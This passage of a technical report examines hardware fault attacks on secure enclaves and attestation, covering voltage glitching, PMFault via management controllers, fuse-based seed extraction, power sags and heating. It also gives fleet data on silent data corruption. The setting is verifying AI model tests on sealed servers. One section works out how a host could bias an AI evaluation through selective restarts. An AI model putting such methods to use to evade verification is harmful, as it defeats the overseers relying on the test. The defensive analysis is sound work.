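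Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin succeeded with voltage glitching on AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processors, then every generation with AMD's protected virtual machines. The equipment cost about $42, and the attack ran automatically once they had found the right length and depth of glitch for each processor. SecurityWeek reported in *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments* that preparing a system took four hours, which it said greatly reduced the practical risk. That seems fair if the attacker is a rogue technician at a cloud company, but not if it is the host that owns the building, which has no limit on its time.

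With their own software on the co-processor, the researchers could decrypt a protected virtual machine's memory and read out the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD had tried to limit the damage from such a leak by making the signing key in its newest design, SEV-SNP, depend on the firmware version. A key stolen from old, flawed firmware is therefore useless once the customer demands a newer version.

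The scheme relies on hashes being impractical to reverse. In simplified form, the chip hashes a secret seed 255 − v times to get the secret for firmware version v. The version 3 secret is thus the seed hashed 252 times, and the version 4 secret is the seed hashed 251 times. Someone who steals the version 4 secret can hash it once more to get the version 3 secret, but can't reverse the hash to get the version 5 secret. Buhren and colleagues obtained secrets from the start of this chain, so they could derive valid keys for every version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

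A host with such a key could forge attestations, and an update could not take the key away because the seed is fixed in the chip. Someone who extracts the key during one period of access can therefore use it long afterwards, so it also matters who may open a server for repairs.

AMD responded that the attack had little practical importance because it required physical access to the server. Robert Buhren disagreed in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, arguing that the attacker needs physical access only to some AMD server processor, not to the one running the victim's program. A dishonest administrator could buy a chip, extract its keys at home and use them against machines in the data centre with chips of the same generation.

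Between two rivals, the risk from extracted keys depends largely on whether the visiting party knows which chips are in the machine. Each AMD chip has its own attestation keys and its own certificate from AMD. The visiting party could record the identity of every processor during the inspection and reject statements signed by any other. The host then couldn't fake the test with keys from a chip it bought elsewhere. Keys from the recorded chips would still work, however, and the host may have had those chips for years before anyone sealed the case. To rule this out, the visiting party would have to supply the processors itself or have them under joint guard from the time of purchase. The sources on the attack do not discuss this arrangement, which is inferred from how the keys work.

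The same laboratory later reported a voltage attack on AMD's Ryzen processors for PCs. AMD said in an August 2023 notice, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, that the method works only on individual machines and with prolonged physical access. It repeated that physical attacks are outside its threat model, but suggested that computer makers look into adding protection on the board.

AMD has since said a little more about servers. Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, summarises AMD's August 2025 notice about an attack on the EPYC 7272, a Zen 2 server processor. AMD again placed the attack out of scope, and added that integrity checks in its newer server processors may deter voltage faults. The entry gives no test results to support this tentative claim.

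These statements leave it unclear whether current server processors are vulnerable to fault injection. The published voltage attacks on AMD's server enclaves cover processors up to Zen 3, and AMD now sells Zen 5. AMD's August 2026 notice on the physical attack that let outsiders run code on the co-processor lists fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers, the first dating from November 2025. That attack therefore affected the current generation, but AMD has not said whether it used voltage. Attacks using devices on the memory connection have succeeded against Intel's current server processors, as Intel's notice on TEE.fail acknowledges, but those devices read data and do not cause faults. Intel (2026) lists a built-in circuit for detecting fault injection in a security report on its PC processors, but this does not establish that its server processors have one.

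The threat models have not changed. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical introduction by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (June 2026), lists voltage glitching among the attacks that the design does not resist. It notes that customers must trust a cloud company as the keeper of the hardware while distrusting it as the operator of the software. A visiting party cannot trust a rival with the hardware, so its protection against board-level attacks depends on the seals, the inspection before sealing and the history of the chips.

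### The management network

*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) describes a software attack that controls the voltage regulator directly. The study used a common Supermicro server board with an Intel Xeon processor that supports SGX. Server voltage regulators often have a second connection, besides the one to the processor, that lets administrators monitor and tune the power supply. On this board, the second connection led to the management controller, which could use it to override the voltage the processor had requested.

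An attacker could exploit this in three ways. Someone with a login for the management network could install altered software on the controller, which did not properly check that updates came from the manufacturer. Someone with administrator rights on the main processor could do the same without the login. The third way required no altered software, because the controller had an ordinary maintenance function that passed messages to other chips, including the regulator. Chen and Oswald attached instruments to the board while working out how it behaved, but the finished attack used only network access and software.

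The researchers tested the attack's reliability with an automated script that asked an enclave to sign a message with RSA and gradually lowered the voltage during signing, stopping at the first fault. If the server crashed, the script restarted it. Of 253 tests over about nine hours, 194 produced a fault and 66 of those revealed the private key, a success rate of 26%, or roughly one key every nine minutes.

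These conditions favored the attacker because the script could make the enclave sign at any time. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the tests failed to produce a key, and some of those may have crashed the server. During a real test of an AI model, the visiting party would notice repeated restarts. Chen and Oswald did not test whether an attacker could corrupt a few of a model's answers, which is a less demanding task.

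They also raised the voltage. The controller could push it to almost twice the processor's rated maximum, and doing this twice destroyed the processor within seconds. They destroyed a second processor of the same model in the same way, then stopped, citing cost and waste. A host that wanted to delay a test could do so more thoroughly this way than by cutting the power, because somebody would have to open the case to replace the processor. The visiting party would find a dead server with its seals intact, and the host could call it an ordinary breakdown.

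SGX attestation did not reveal any of this, because it covers only what the processor can measure. The management controller's software is stored on a separate memory chip that the processor does not check. After Plundervolt, attestation included whether the processor's own voltage control was off. On the Supermicro board, it would have correctly shown that this control was off while the management controller was changing the voltage by another route.

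Chen and Oswald doubt that the attestation could easily cover the gap. The processor would have to check whether anything else on the board can command the regulator and whether the software on every such component is genuine, and it has no independent way to do so. Some of the boards have a small physical switch, missing from the manual, that disconnects the regulator from the management controller, but the processor cannot verify the switch's position either. Plug-in cards share some of the same connections, so Chen and Oswald warn that a compromised card, such as a graphics processor, might also be able to send commands to the regulator, though they did not demonstrate this. (Researchers have also attacked the voltage and clock of graphics processors.) Chen and Oswald think a lasting solution has to be inside the processor's package, either as a sensor that monitors the incoming voltage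 or as a regulator built into the chip.

The researchers told Intel and Supermicro about the attack in the spring of 2022. Intel checked its own server boards, found them not vulnerable, and did not comment on the effect on SGX. Supermicro accepted the findings and said it was looking into fixes for the affected generation of boards. It also sent the researchers a next-generation board, which it had designed before hearing of the attack.

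That board blocked PMFault at several points. Its management controller accepted only updates signed by the manufacturer and filtered out messages to the regulator, and the main processor had no connection to the regulator's management port. Chen and Oswald judged the board not directly vulnerable, but cautioned that the controller's software is complex and might contain undiscovered flaws. Signed updates are also a weaker safeguard between states than between a company and its customers, because if the manufacturer is based in the host's country, the host's government might be able to demand a signature. This is speculation, but a visiting party would have reason to ask who holds the signing key.

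It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond these boards. Chen and Oswald crashed two other Supermicro boards of the older generation by undervolting them remotely. On a board from another maker, ASRock, they could switch off the processor's power from the operating system but could not set the voltage precisely. They said they had too little hardware to describe the whole market. All their work on enclaves concerned SGX on one older processor, so it doesn't show that the same attack works on the newer designs that protect whole virtual machines, or on servers built for AI.

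In principle, the newer designs have a similar gap. Asad and colleagues list management software among the things a customer of AMD's enclaves does not need to trust, and voltage glitching among the things the physical host must not do. A management controller that can change the voltage belongs on both lists, and it is unclear from the documents which rule applies to it.

The management controller can be dangerous even when it has no control over the voltage. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's Zen 3 server processors without touching the hardware. They used the management controller to replace the firmware with an old version that had a known flaw. The flaw let them run their own code on the security co-processor and extract the seed behind the attestation keys, the same kind of secret the Berlin team extracted.

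The seed was still out of reach, because the chip stores it in fuses and blocks reads of them soon after it starts. But AMD had not blocked writes. A fuse stands for 0 until it is blown and for 1 afterwards, and blowing it again changes nothing. Shen and Qin blew one fuse, restarted the server and looked at the attestation key. If the key had changed, the bit had been 0; otherwise, it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits gave them the whole seed. They also found a quicker method, which used the fuses to make the chip accept their own signing key in place of AMD's.

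Both methods involve restarting the server, so a host could not use them unnoticed during a test. It could use them beforehand, or between tests if the management network stays connected. The stolen seed remains valid afterwards. Shen and Qin write that obtaining the seed previously required complex physical attacks. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an additional firmware check that blocks the first step, and the researchers claim the full result only for Zen 3. They informed AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a notice on the firmware flaw in May. The simplest precaution for a visiting party is to refuse Zen 3 servers.

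### What a seal on the case would have stopped

The table puts the experiments in order of access, with the two from 2026 that used no voltage or clock faults included for comparison.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect shown | What happened next | Would a sealed case have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLKSCREW (2017) | Malicious driver on a phone | Leaked AES key; unauthorised code in the enclave | Makers reproduced it and began work on fixes | No |
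| Plundervolt (2019–2020) | Administrator rights on a PC | Leaked RSA and AES keys; enclave data written to open memory | Intel disabled the control and added its state to attestation | No |
| StackWarp (2026) | Administrator rights on an AMD server | Leaked RSA key; takeover of a virtual machine | AMD issued updates | No |
| VoltPillager (2020–2021) | Device attached to the board | Leaked keys; delayed memory writes | Intel called it out of scope | Yes, if no device was inside already |
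| AMD co-processor attack (2021) | Device attached to the board | Decrypted memory; keys for false attestations | AMD stressed the need for physical access | Yes, if nobody had attacked the chip earlier |
| PMFault (2023) | Management network, or administrator rights | Leaked RSA key; crashes; destroyed processors | Next generation of boards judged not directly vulnerable | No |
| Seed extraction by Shen and Qin (2026) | Firmware replaced through the management controller | Keys for false attestations | Zen 4 and Zen 5 not open to the first step | No |

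A seal protects against attacks that need contact with the board, provided the machine was clean when the two sides closed it, but not against attacks through software or the management network. A visiting party can deal with the software attacks more easily, because the makers have issued fixes for the known ones on servers and PCs, and attestation can show whether a machine has them. The host has the login to the management network, and on the board that Chen and Oswald studied, attestation did not reveal what the controller was doing. The management network is therefore the best-demonstrated way for a host to cause faults in a sealed server without breaking a seal. The demonstration was done on a laboratory bench with an older model of board, so it is a reason to examine a particular server's controller and its link to the regulator before closing the case, but not proof that the attack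 would work on that server.

In all of the voltage attacks, the attacker instructed the regulator to output the wrong voltage. None of these researchers tampered with the electricity entering the server. A host in its switchroom can disturb that electricity but cannot send instructions to the regulator. For an attack from there to work, some of the disturbance would have to get through the server's power supply and the regulator, which are both designed to smooth it out.

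## Engineering tests: what building power and cooling can do to a closed server

No known public experiment has produced a useful fault in an enclave by disturbing a building's electricity supply. Electrical engineers have studied such disturbances for decades, because brief drops in mains voltage crash computers and halt factories. Their tests give a good idea of when a computer stops, but the engineers did not check whether it made mistakes first. The lack of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that none is possible, though the way power supplies work makes such an attack look difficult.

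### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre at many thousands of volts, and *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages between there and the processor. Transformers lower the voltage to around 480 V of alternating current (AC). An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has batteries that take over when the grid fails. Distribution units carry the electricity to the racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current (DC), usually at 48 V. On the server's board, one converter lowers this to about 12 V, and the voltage regulator lowers that to the 1 V or less that the chip needs.

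In the server-room example, the seals begin at the racks. The host runs everything upstream of them, so it can open a breaker, switch to generators or disturb the supply in subtler ways. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of how data centres respond to electrical disturbances, notes that a fault in one of a site's own cables can cause a voltage dip too severe for server power supplies even when the grid is healthy.

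A good UPS does little to protect the visiting party, because the host controls the UPS too. The usual type in large data centres, called double conversion, turns all the incoming electricity into DC and back into AC, so the racks never receive grid power directly. Some units also have an energy-saving "eco mode", which passes grid power straight through and steps in within a few milliseconds of a disturbance. The host chooses the mode, and could also replace the UPS with a programmable source set to output any voltage the host wants. Such equipment exists at the scale of a whole building. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes two grid simulators at a US national laboratory, rated at 7 and 20 megavolt-amperes, which is enough for thousands of servers.

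ON.energy used these simulators to show that its UPS could keep a load running when the grid voltage fell to zero, according to North American Clean Energy's *ON.energy Demonstrates Zero-Voltage Ride-Through for AI Data Centers in Independent Testing*. One simulator replaced the grid and the other replaced the computers, so the test could not have revealed a calculation error.

The rack's power supply is the first stage that the host cannot access while the seals are intact. It keeps its output steady by drawing more current when the input voltage falls. Cheerla cites a data centre of about 200 megawatts where a grid fault halved the voltage at the main switchboard. The current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes and the site kept running, so the equipment behind the switchboard still received about as much power as before.

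The converter and regulator on the board then correct most of what remains. Song and colleagues put the final regulator's response time at under a microsecond. Suppose the mains voltage falls by 20%, and each of the three stages inside the seals passes on a tenth of the change. The chip's 1 V supply would then fall by 0.2 millivolts. The programmable chip mentioned earlier made its first errors about 190 millivolts below its normal voltage, so the disturbance would be nearly a thousand times too small to cause errors. The tenfold reduction at each stage is an assumption, and real power supplies block some frequencies better than others, but the disturbance could be many times larger than this estimate and still be too small.

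| Stage | Can the host change it with the seals intact? | What happens to a short dip |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | Yes | It passes through |
| UPS | Yes | The UPS fills it in, unless the host sets it not to |
| Distribution panels and cables | Yes | It passes through, and the host can also create one here |
| Rack power supply | Only its input | A capacitor covers a total loss of about 20 ms at full load |
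| Battery in the rack, if fitted | No | It covers tens of seconds |
| Board converter and voltage regulator | No, except on boards where the management controller can command the regulator | They correct most of what remains |

### The move to high-voltage direct current

This layout is changing because AI racks draw so much power. A 1-megawatt rack needs about 20,000 amperes at 48 V, which requires impractically thick metal bars, but only 1,250 amperes at 800 V. Song and colleagues report that the industry is moving to 800 V DC for this reason, and cite an NVIDIA estimate that 800 V DC distribution needs 45% less copper than 415 V AC.

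In the new design, equipment beside the rack or elsewhere in the building converts AC to DC, and converters on the server trays do more of the voltage reduction. If the seals still begin at the rack, the AC conversion and its stored energy are on the host's side. The host could then directly set the DC voltage entering the rack, with fewer stages between it and the chip. The tray converters would still regulate their output, so the host would not control the chip's voltage. But a visiting party would have good reason to want the conversion equipment and some battery storage inside the sealed area. This is an inference from the layout, as the engineering literature does not cover hostile operators.

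Racks on a shared DC supply can also disturb each other. A server's power supply draws nearly constant power P, so when its input voltage V drops by a small amount Δv, its current rises by about (P/V²) × Δv. For a 1-megawatt rack at 800 V, that is about 1.6 extra amperes for each volt lost. The extra current lowers the voltage on the shared wires slightly further, so every rack draws still more current. If the supply cannot compensate, the voltage may oscillate or collapse. A host with its own racks on the same supply could try to start an oscillation by switching those racks' load on and off.

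Broadly similar oscillations have occurred by accident on AC supplies. Song and colleagues list one of about 11 cycles a second in a Meta data centre in 2017, caused by an interaction between the servers' power supplies and the building's wiring. The incidents they describe involved oscillating power or lost load. They do not mention wrong calculations, but the engineers who investigated were examining the electricity.

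### How long a power supply lasts without input

A power supply can make up for low voltage by drawing more current, but during a complete gap it has to live off the energy in a capacitor. The time it can do so is the hold-up time. Shareef, Mohamed and Marzuki, in *Voltage Sags and Equipment Sensitivity*, give the formula:

hold-up time = C × (V₁² − V₂²) / (2 × P)

C is the capacitance, V₁ the capacitor's normal voltage, V₂ the lowest voltage at which the next stage still works, and P the power drawn.

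A 3-kilowatt power supply needs 3,000 × 0.02 = 60 joules of stored energy to keep a server running at full load for 20 ms, one cycle of 50 Hz mains, after losing input power. If its capacitor can discharge from 400 V to 300 V, the required capacitance is 2 × 60 / (400² − 300²), or about 1.7 millifarads. The same capacitor would last 40 ms if the server drew half the power.

During those 20 ms, the later stages keep producing their normal output, then switch off. With this power supply, a gap of 15 ms has no effect on the processor, and a gap of 25 ms turns it off. Two gaps of 15 ms in quick succession also turn it off. The server uses 45 of the 60 joules during the first gap, so unless the capacitor has time to recharge, the remaining 15 joules run out 5 ms into the second. The host can use such gaps to choose when the server fails, but not to hold the processor at a voltage slightly below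 normal.

As the processor's voltage falls to zero, it passes through a range in which the processor is prone to errors. Suppose the processor draws 300 amperes and its regulator has 10 millifarads of capacitors at the output. Once the regulator stops, the voltage falls by 30 millivolts, the width of that range on one processor tested in the Plundervolt paper, in one microsecond, or about 2,000 clock cycles at 2 GHz. The processor could well make errors in that time, but they would help the host only if a wrong result left the machine before it shut down.

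Computers also have a safeguard against running on a failing supply. The power supply sends the board a "power good" signal and withdraws it when the input voltage gets too low, normally before the output fails. The board then resets the processor. *Analysis of personal computer ride through capability*, another study of sags, describes tests that altered the undervoltage detector behind this signal to help PCs survive longer sags. A host that supplied the power units could have altered them before the inspection to weaken this safeguard, so inspectors should check the power supplies as well as the boards.

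### What happened to computers in voltage tests

Engineers call a brief drop in mains voltage a sag. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) publishes a curve of the sags that most computer equipment for 120 V mains can typically tolerate. Such equipment should keep working at 80% of normal voltage for 10 seconds, at 70% for half a second, and with no voltage at all for 20 ms. A deeper or longer sag may stop the equipment from working properly but should not damage it, whereas too much voltage can.

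The curve describes typical equipment and is not a design standard. It assumes that a machine has fully settled after one disturbance before the next arrives, so it offers no assurance against a host that causes voltage sags in quick succession. It also does not distinguish a computer that restarts from one that keeps running with a wrong number.

Shareef and colleagues tested five PCs with processors from the Pentium III to the Core 2 Duo. Each PC ran a program that reorganised its disk while a sag generator lowered the mains voltage for one cycle at a time, in steps of 2.5% down to zero. They then lengthened the sag by a cycle and repeated the series. They tested each critical combination of depth and length at least three times, and counted a reboot as a failure.

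Depending on the machine, the PCs began to reboot when a sag lasted 160 to 280 ms and left no more than 25% to 50% of the normal voltage. Shorter sags had no effect even if the voltage fell to zero, and shallower sags had no effect however long they lasted. One PC ran through 200 ms with no mains power but rebooted when a sag to half voltage lasted 220 ms. The recordings show that it rebooted because the capacitor's voltage fell to the power supply's limit of 154 V during the longer sag, and the "power good" signal switched off.

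These PCs lasted far longer than the 20 ms in the worked example, probably because they drew much less power than their supplies could provide. An AI server at full load would have less time. Other studies found different voltage limits. *Voltage Influence on Typical Protection and Controls* (Kueck, 2011), a review for an association of electricity companies, reproduces curves in which PCs needed between 50% and 80% of normal voltage. Cheerla gives 50% to 70% for data-centre equipment, depending on how long the sag lasts.

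Shareef and colleagues therefore observed restarts, but they would have missed a silent error. They noted anything they could see or hear and briefly checked that a PC worked after a reboot, but they did not compare its calculations with known answers. *Immunity level of personal computers to voltage sags* also counted a distorted picture on the monitor as a failure, which is no better as a test of arithmetic because the monitor has its own circuits. The sharp limits do suggest that the PCs either had proper power or shut down, with little in between.

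More recent papers on data centres predict the same outcome. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) attributes data centres' sensitivity to the small amount of energy stored in their power supplies, which tend to trip on deep, short sags unless a UPS protects them. *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) says that servers may reset or shut down if a sag lasts longer than the equipment can ride through, and that data centres use UPS systems to prevent this.

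Accidents have shown how whole data centres respond to power faults. In July 2024, lightning in Northern Virginia caused a fault on a power line, and repeated attempts to reconnect the line produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) explains that many data centres count dips and switch to backup power after the third one in a minute, then stay on it until somebody resets the system by hand. In July 2026, a single fault in the same region led data centres to move about 3,800 megawatts to backup power, according to Cheerla. The sites switched over to protect their computers. Reports on these events measure lost demand, so a few wrong answers from those computers would not appear in them.

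The experiment needed to settle the matter looks fairly simple. The two sides could take a server identical to the one in the test, have it run calculations with known answers, subject it to sags of every depth and length up to the point where it restarts, and check every result. A simulation could not replace this experiment. Cheerla found only two published comparisons between a standard electrical model of a data centre and a measured sag, and the model did not match the measurements in either. In one, the model's default settings produced a 112% error in the current during a deep sag.

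### Heating memory and processors

The best-known heating experiment is the 2003 one with the 50 W lamp described earlier. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel attacked the Java virtual machine, software meant to run Java programs from strangers safely. It checks in advance that a program never treats one kind of data as another, for example a number as a memory address, but a bit that flips after the check can break this rule.

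Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that arranged its data so that almost any flipped bit would let it take over the virtual machine. On products from Sun and IBM, a single flipped bit was enough about 70% of the time. Errors in several bits at once worked less often.

A host would find this much harder to repeat on a sealed server. Error correction and the need for the attacker's own program are obstacles, as mentioned earlier. The lamp also heated only one memory chip, while warm coolant heats the entire machine. If an error does get through in an enclave's encrypted memory, decryption turns the whole surrounding block into random-looking data, which is more likely to crash a program than to give the attacker control of it.

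Memory also has some protection against ordinary heat. As a rule of thumb, the time a memory cell holds its charge halves with every 10°C rise. A weak cell that lasts 1.2 seconds at 45°C would last 75 ms at 85°C and about 38 ms at 95°C. DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, normally refreshes each cell every 64 ms, but the standard requires a refresh every 32 ms above 85°C. The shorter interval would preserve the weak cell's bit at 95°C, where the normal one would be too long. To cause errors, the host would have to heat the memory beyond the range the manufacturer tested, without any other part of the server shutting down first.

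Cold, by contrast, can help a memory chip keep its contents for a while after the power goes off. Researchers have used this to read data from computers that had just been switched off. But they needed access to the machines, and an enclave's memory is encrypted.

Hutter and Schmidt's heating attack on RSA, described earlier, used a microcontroller, a simple processor of the kind found in appliances. An attacker can keep such a chip hot and collect signatures until an error affects only one half of the calculation, but a server would normally shut down before such an error occurred.

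### Why heat is slow and usually ends in a shutdown

A chip's temperature cannot change quickly, because the metal attached to it has to warm up as well. With no cooling at all, a 700-watt graphics processor attached to 1 kilogram of copper would warm by about 1.8°C per second and take 22 seconds to warm by 40°C. Its temperature would rise by only about 0.002°C during a signature that takes one millisecond, so the host cannot heat the chip for just part of the signature. Warm air or coolant from the building acts even more slowly, because it has to warm the pipes, the room and the server first.

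As the chip nears its temperature limit, it throttles, lowering its clock speed to produce less heat. A slower clock gives signals more time to arrive, so throttling makes timing errors less likely if the voltage stays the same. If the chip keeps heating up, it switches off. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) explains that data centre operators also measure the air entering the servers and shut down machines or entire racks if it gets too warm. The host can ignore its own alarms, but the limits inside the chips still apply.

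Throttling can still affect a test. A model given an hour to break into a practice network will get less done on a slow processor, and may score lower even if the processor makes no arithmetic errors. If the host owns the model and a low score means a pass, the host benefits from supplying warm coolant. The attestation would be valid because the agreed software did run. This is an inference, but it requires no new attack technique. The two sides could prevent it by limiting the model's steps instead of its time.

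Security researchers have mostly studied thermal attacks by outsiders. In shared data centres, a customer can run programs that produce enough heat to overload the cooling. Saridou and colleagues cite a study in which an attack on 2% of the servers affected temperatures throughout the data centre. They describe slow servers, worn hardware and downtime, but not leaked keys. A host can simply change the set point of its cooling system. Normal settings vary a lot. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (Arroba, Risco-Martín and colleagues, 2023) mentions rooms as cold as 13°C and newer ones at 24°C to 27°C, so a host could warm a cold room by 10°C and still claim to follow common practice.

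Heat might be more useful combined with another attack. For example, if a processor makes errors after a smaller voltage drop when warm, it would be easier to disturb through the management controller. Records from working data centres contain some evidence on temperature and failures, but there seems to be no published case of warm air or coolant alone producing a useful fault in an enclave.

### Restarting a test until it gives the right answer

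The host can certainly stop the server, either by interrupting the power for longer than the hold-up time or by making the cooling fail. It can also make the stoppage look like an accident, because such accidents happen. Song and colleagues mention a site in Dallas where a generator failed in 2024 and the UPS ran until its batteries were empty.

A stoppage delays the test. It can also change the result, but only if results vary between runs, the host has some idea of how a run is going, and the rules discard interrupted runs. AI models often meet the first condition because they choose their words partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

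Suppose the host's model has a 30% chance of passing a test on any given run. The host cuts the power whenever a run is heading for failure, and the rules allow up to five restarts. The model fails the test only if all six runs go badly, which has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so it passes about 88% of the time. The host does this without altering a calculation or opening a case, and the final run is genuine.

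The host would rarely know exactly how a run is going. The table shows how the chance of passing depends on how well the host can judge a run's progress. In each case, the host stops every run it expects to fail until it has no restarts left, and the last run counts.

| Restarts allowed | Host always judges a run correctly | Host is right 80% of the time | Host cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
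| 1 | 51% | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% | 30% |

Encryption hides the questions and answers from the host, but not how much electricity the servers use or when they send data. Cheerla describes a utility that noticed a regular swing in a data centre's demand, about once every two and a half seconds. The computing work caused the swing, though engineers at first thought it was a problem with the grid. A host has meters much closer to the servers. If a model stops running as soon as it has broken into a practice network, a sudden fall in power use might reveal that it succeeded. It is unclear how accurate such guesses would be for a real test.

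The host can use the same method against a visiting party whose own model is under test. If the model has a 90% chance of passing and the host interrupts every run that is about to succeed, up to five times, the chance of passing falls to 0.9⁶, or 53%.

The visiting party can remedy this by counting every start itself, including those that never produced a result. The keys disappear when the hardware resets, so the server has to request the key to the model or the test questions again after each restart. The visiting party's key server can number these requests and refuse any beyond an agreed limit. This works only if the agreed software never saves the key to disk, which the visiting party can check in the code before the test.

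The two sides must also decide in advance how to score an interrupted run. If the host's own model is under test, they could count the run as a failure, so that the host gains nothing by cutting the power. If the visiting party's model is under test, that rule would let the host make it fail by opening a breaker, so it is better to keep the answers already given and continue from the next question. The server would have to encrypt each answer and send it out as soon as the model finished it, and the record would need to show which question each interruption affected. Otherwise, the host could still use power cuts to make the model fail individual questions.

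## Fleet records: how often processors err and break with no attacker

Processors also return wrong results when nobody is attacking them. Companies that run very large numbers of chips regularly find such processors, and several have published how many they found and how the errors behaved. A visiting party needs these figures to recognise when a host has more failures than an honest one would.

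### How operators find silent errors

Silent data corruption is hard to count because the hardware does not report it. Google engineers suspect a server after a customer complains about corrupted data, a screening test fails, or they trace a run of crashes to one machine. They then take the server out of service for further testing. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 of these servers, from a fleet of several million.

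Ordinary tests compare a program's output with a known answer or with the output of another core. Vavelidou and colleagues instead altered programs to run individual instructions twice and compare the results. Most of the defects were intermittent, so a faulty chip often produced two different results for the same instruction. In one set of programs, the new checks found 89 defective servers, compared with 64 for the older checks. Other programs brought the total to 100. This total isn't an error rate for Google's fleet, because Google had picked the 3,000 servers for their suspicious behaviour.

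Passing a test is weak evidence that a chip is sound. The researchers also studied 20 servers that had failed a test by Google or the manufacturer, and six of them never made an error in the new experiments. On the others, they isolated failing instructions and repeated them for 100 hours with the inputs that had previously produced errors. Only one server made the error again. An error may depend on what the processor was doing just beforehand, and on noise in its power supply, its clock speed and its temperature.

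### The Alibaba study

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more precise count, from tests of over a million Alibaba Cloud processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. Alibaba ran 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer when processors arrived, again before the machines went into service, and then in rotation while customers were using them.

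The tests found silent errors in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors. Alibaba caught 90% of these before the machines went into service. The rest, 0.348 per 10,000, had passed the earlier tests. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and newer designs were no better.

Some faulty processors made an error only once in 100 minutes, while others made hundreds a minute. Faulty processors can also crash. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extension of the study, describes one processor with 7,205 recorded errors, 16% of which were crashes. An undervolted processor also produces both crashes and wrong answers, so seeing both doesn't by itself tell a visiting party whether the chip is defective or the host has lowered its voltage.

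These records can miss deliberate faults. Alibaba counted a processor as faulty only after the manufacturer had confirmed the defect, so a healthy processor that erred once because of a brief disturbance would pass its later tests and never be counted. Alibaba also kept its power and cooling as steady as it could. The study therefore measures how many chips are defective under good conditions, not how often a hostile host could make a sound chip fail.

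### Errors that rise with temperature

Wang and colleagues examined 27 of the faulty processors closely. In six of them, the logarithm of the error rate rose in a straight line with the temperature of the core:

log₁₀(errors per minute) = a + b × temperature

The constants a and b depend on the processor and the program. As an illustration, if b were 0.1 per degree, a processor would make ten times as many errors after warming by 10°C, and 100 times as many after warming by 20°C. The three cases that the researchers plotted fit the relationship fairly closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.92.

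One processor running one test program produced errors only above 59°C, and none in several days of testing below that. The processor idled at about 45°C, and 59°C was well within its normal range. Because this was a single processor and program, 59°C is not a general limit.

Heavy use heats a processor, so it is hard to tell whether heat or use causes the errors. Wang and colleagues separated the two by running a heating program on some cores and the test on others. More use raised the error rate even when the temperature hardly changed, so use matters as well as heat. In another case, a defective core made errors only while its neighbours were busy. The cores shared a cooler but not the defective part, and the neighbours' heat was enough to trigger the errors.

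A host could exploit this by keeping the server room warm but within specification. If it warmed a cold room by 10°C, as described earlier, and the servers' fans did not compensate, a processor at 52°C might reach about 62°C, enough to cause errors in a chip like the one with the 59°C threshold. This is an inference from tests on individual processors, since nobody in the study varied the room temperature.

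The host would need a defective chip, and even then it couldn't choose which result went wrong, because the defect determines which operations can fail and the timing is largely a matter of chance. Alibaba found hundreds of faulty processors in its fleet. A host with a fleet that large could improve its odds by keeping some of the faulty processors it found and installing them in the test servers before the inspection. It could then change the temperature, which might make the defects worse. A visiting party could prevent this by bringing its own processors or by choosing them at random from a large stock.

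Defective chips might also be more sensitive to voltage. The previous section's estimate for a dip in the mains assumed a healthy chip, but a chip with a slow path might have a much smaller margin. No published test has run a known defective processor on a disturbed building supply, so this would be a sensible addition to the power tests proposed earlier.

### Defective GPUs in AI training

The best recent evidence on graphics processors (GPUs) comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which trains language models on clusters of about 10,000 GPUs. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during training. Training already does some calculations twice, so their software compared the two results. It ran a quick check on other calculations and repeated only the suspicious ones. The checks slowed training by less than 1%.

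In 35 million GPU-hours, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure in training. Every GPU involved erred again, seconds to days later. Unlike Alibaba's tests, this method could have caught a one-off error in a healthy GPU, but none appeared. One-off errors therefore seem to be rarer than defective GPUs when power and cooling are steady, although the software checked only a sample of some calculations and could have missed a few.

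The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of the eight faulty machines still available to the researchers. These machines had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, so their faults were probably harder to catch than average. Another GPU passed every diagnostic test after a restart, then failed the same way a month later.

Researchers from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University examined 23 defective GPUs in more detail, possibly including some of the same ones (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SDCs in the Wild*). When they reran the work that had exposed each defect, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

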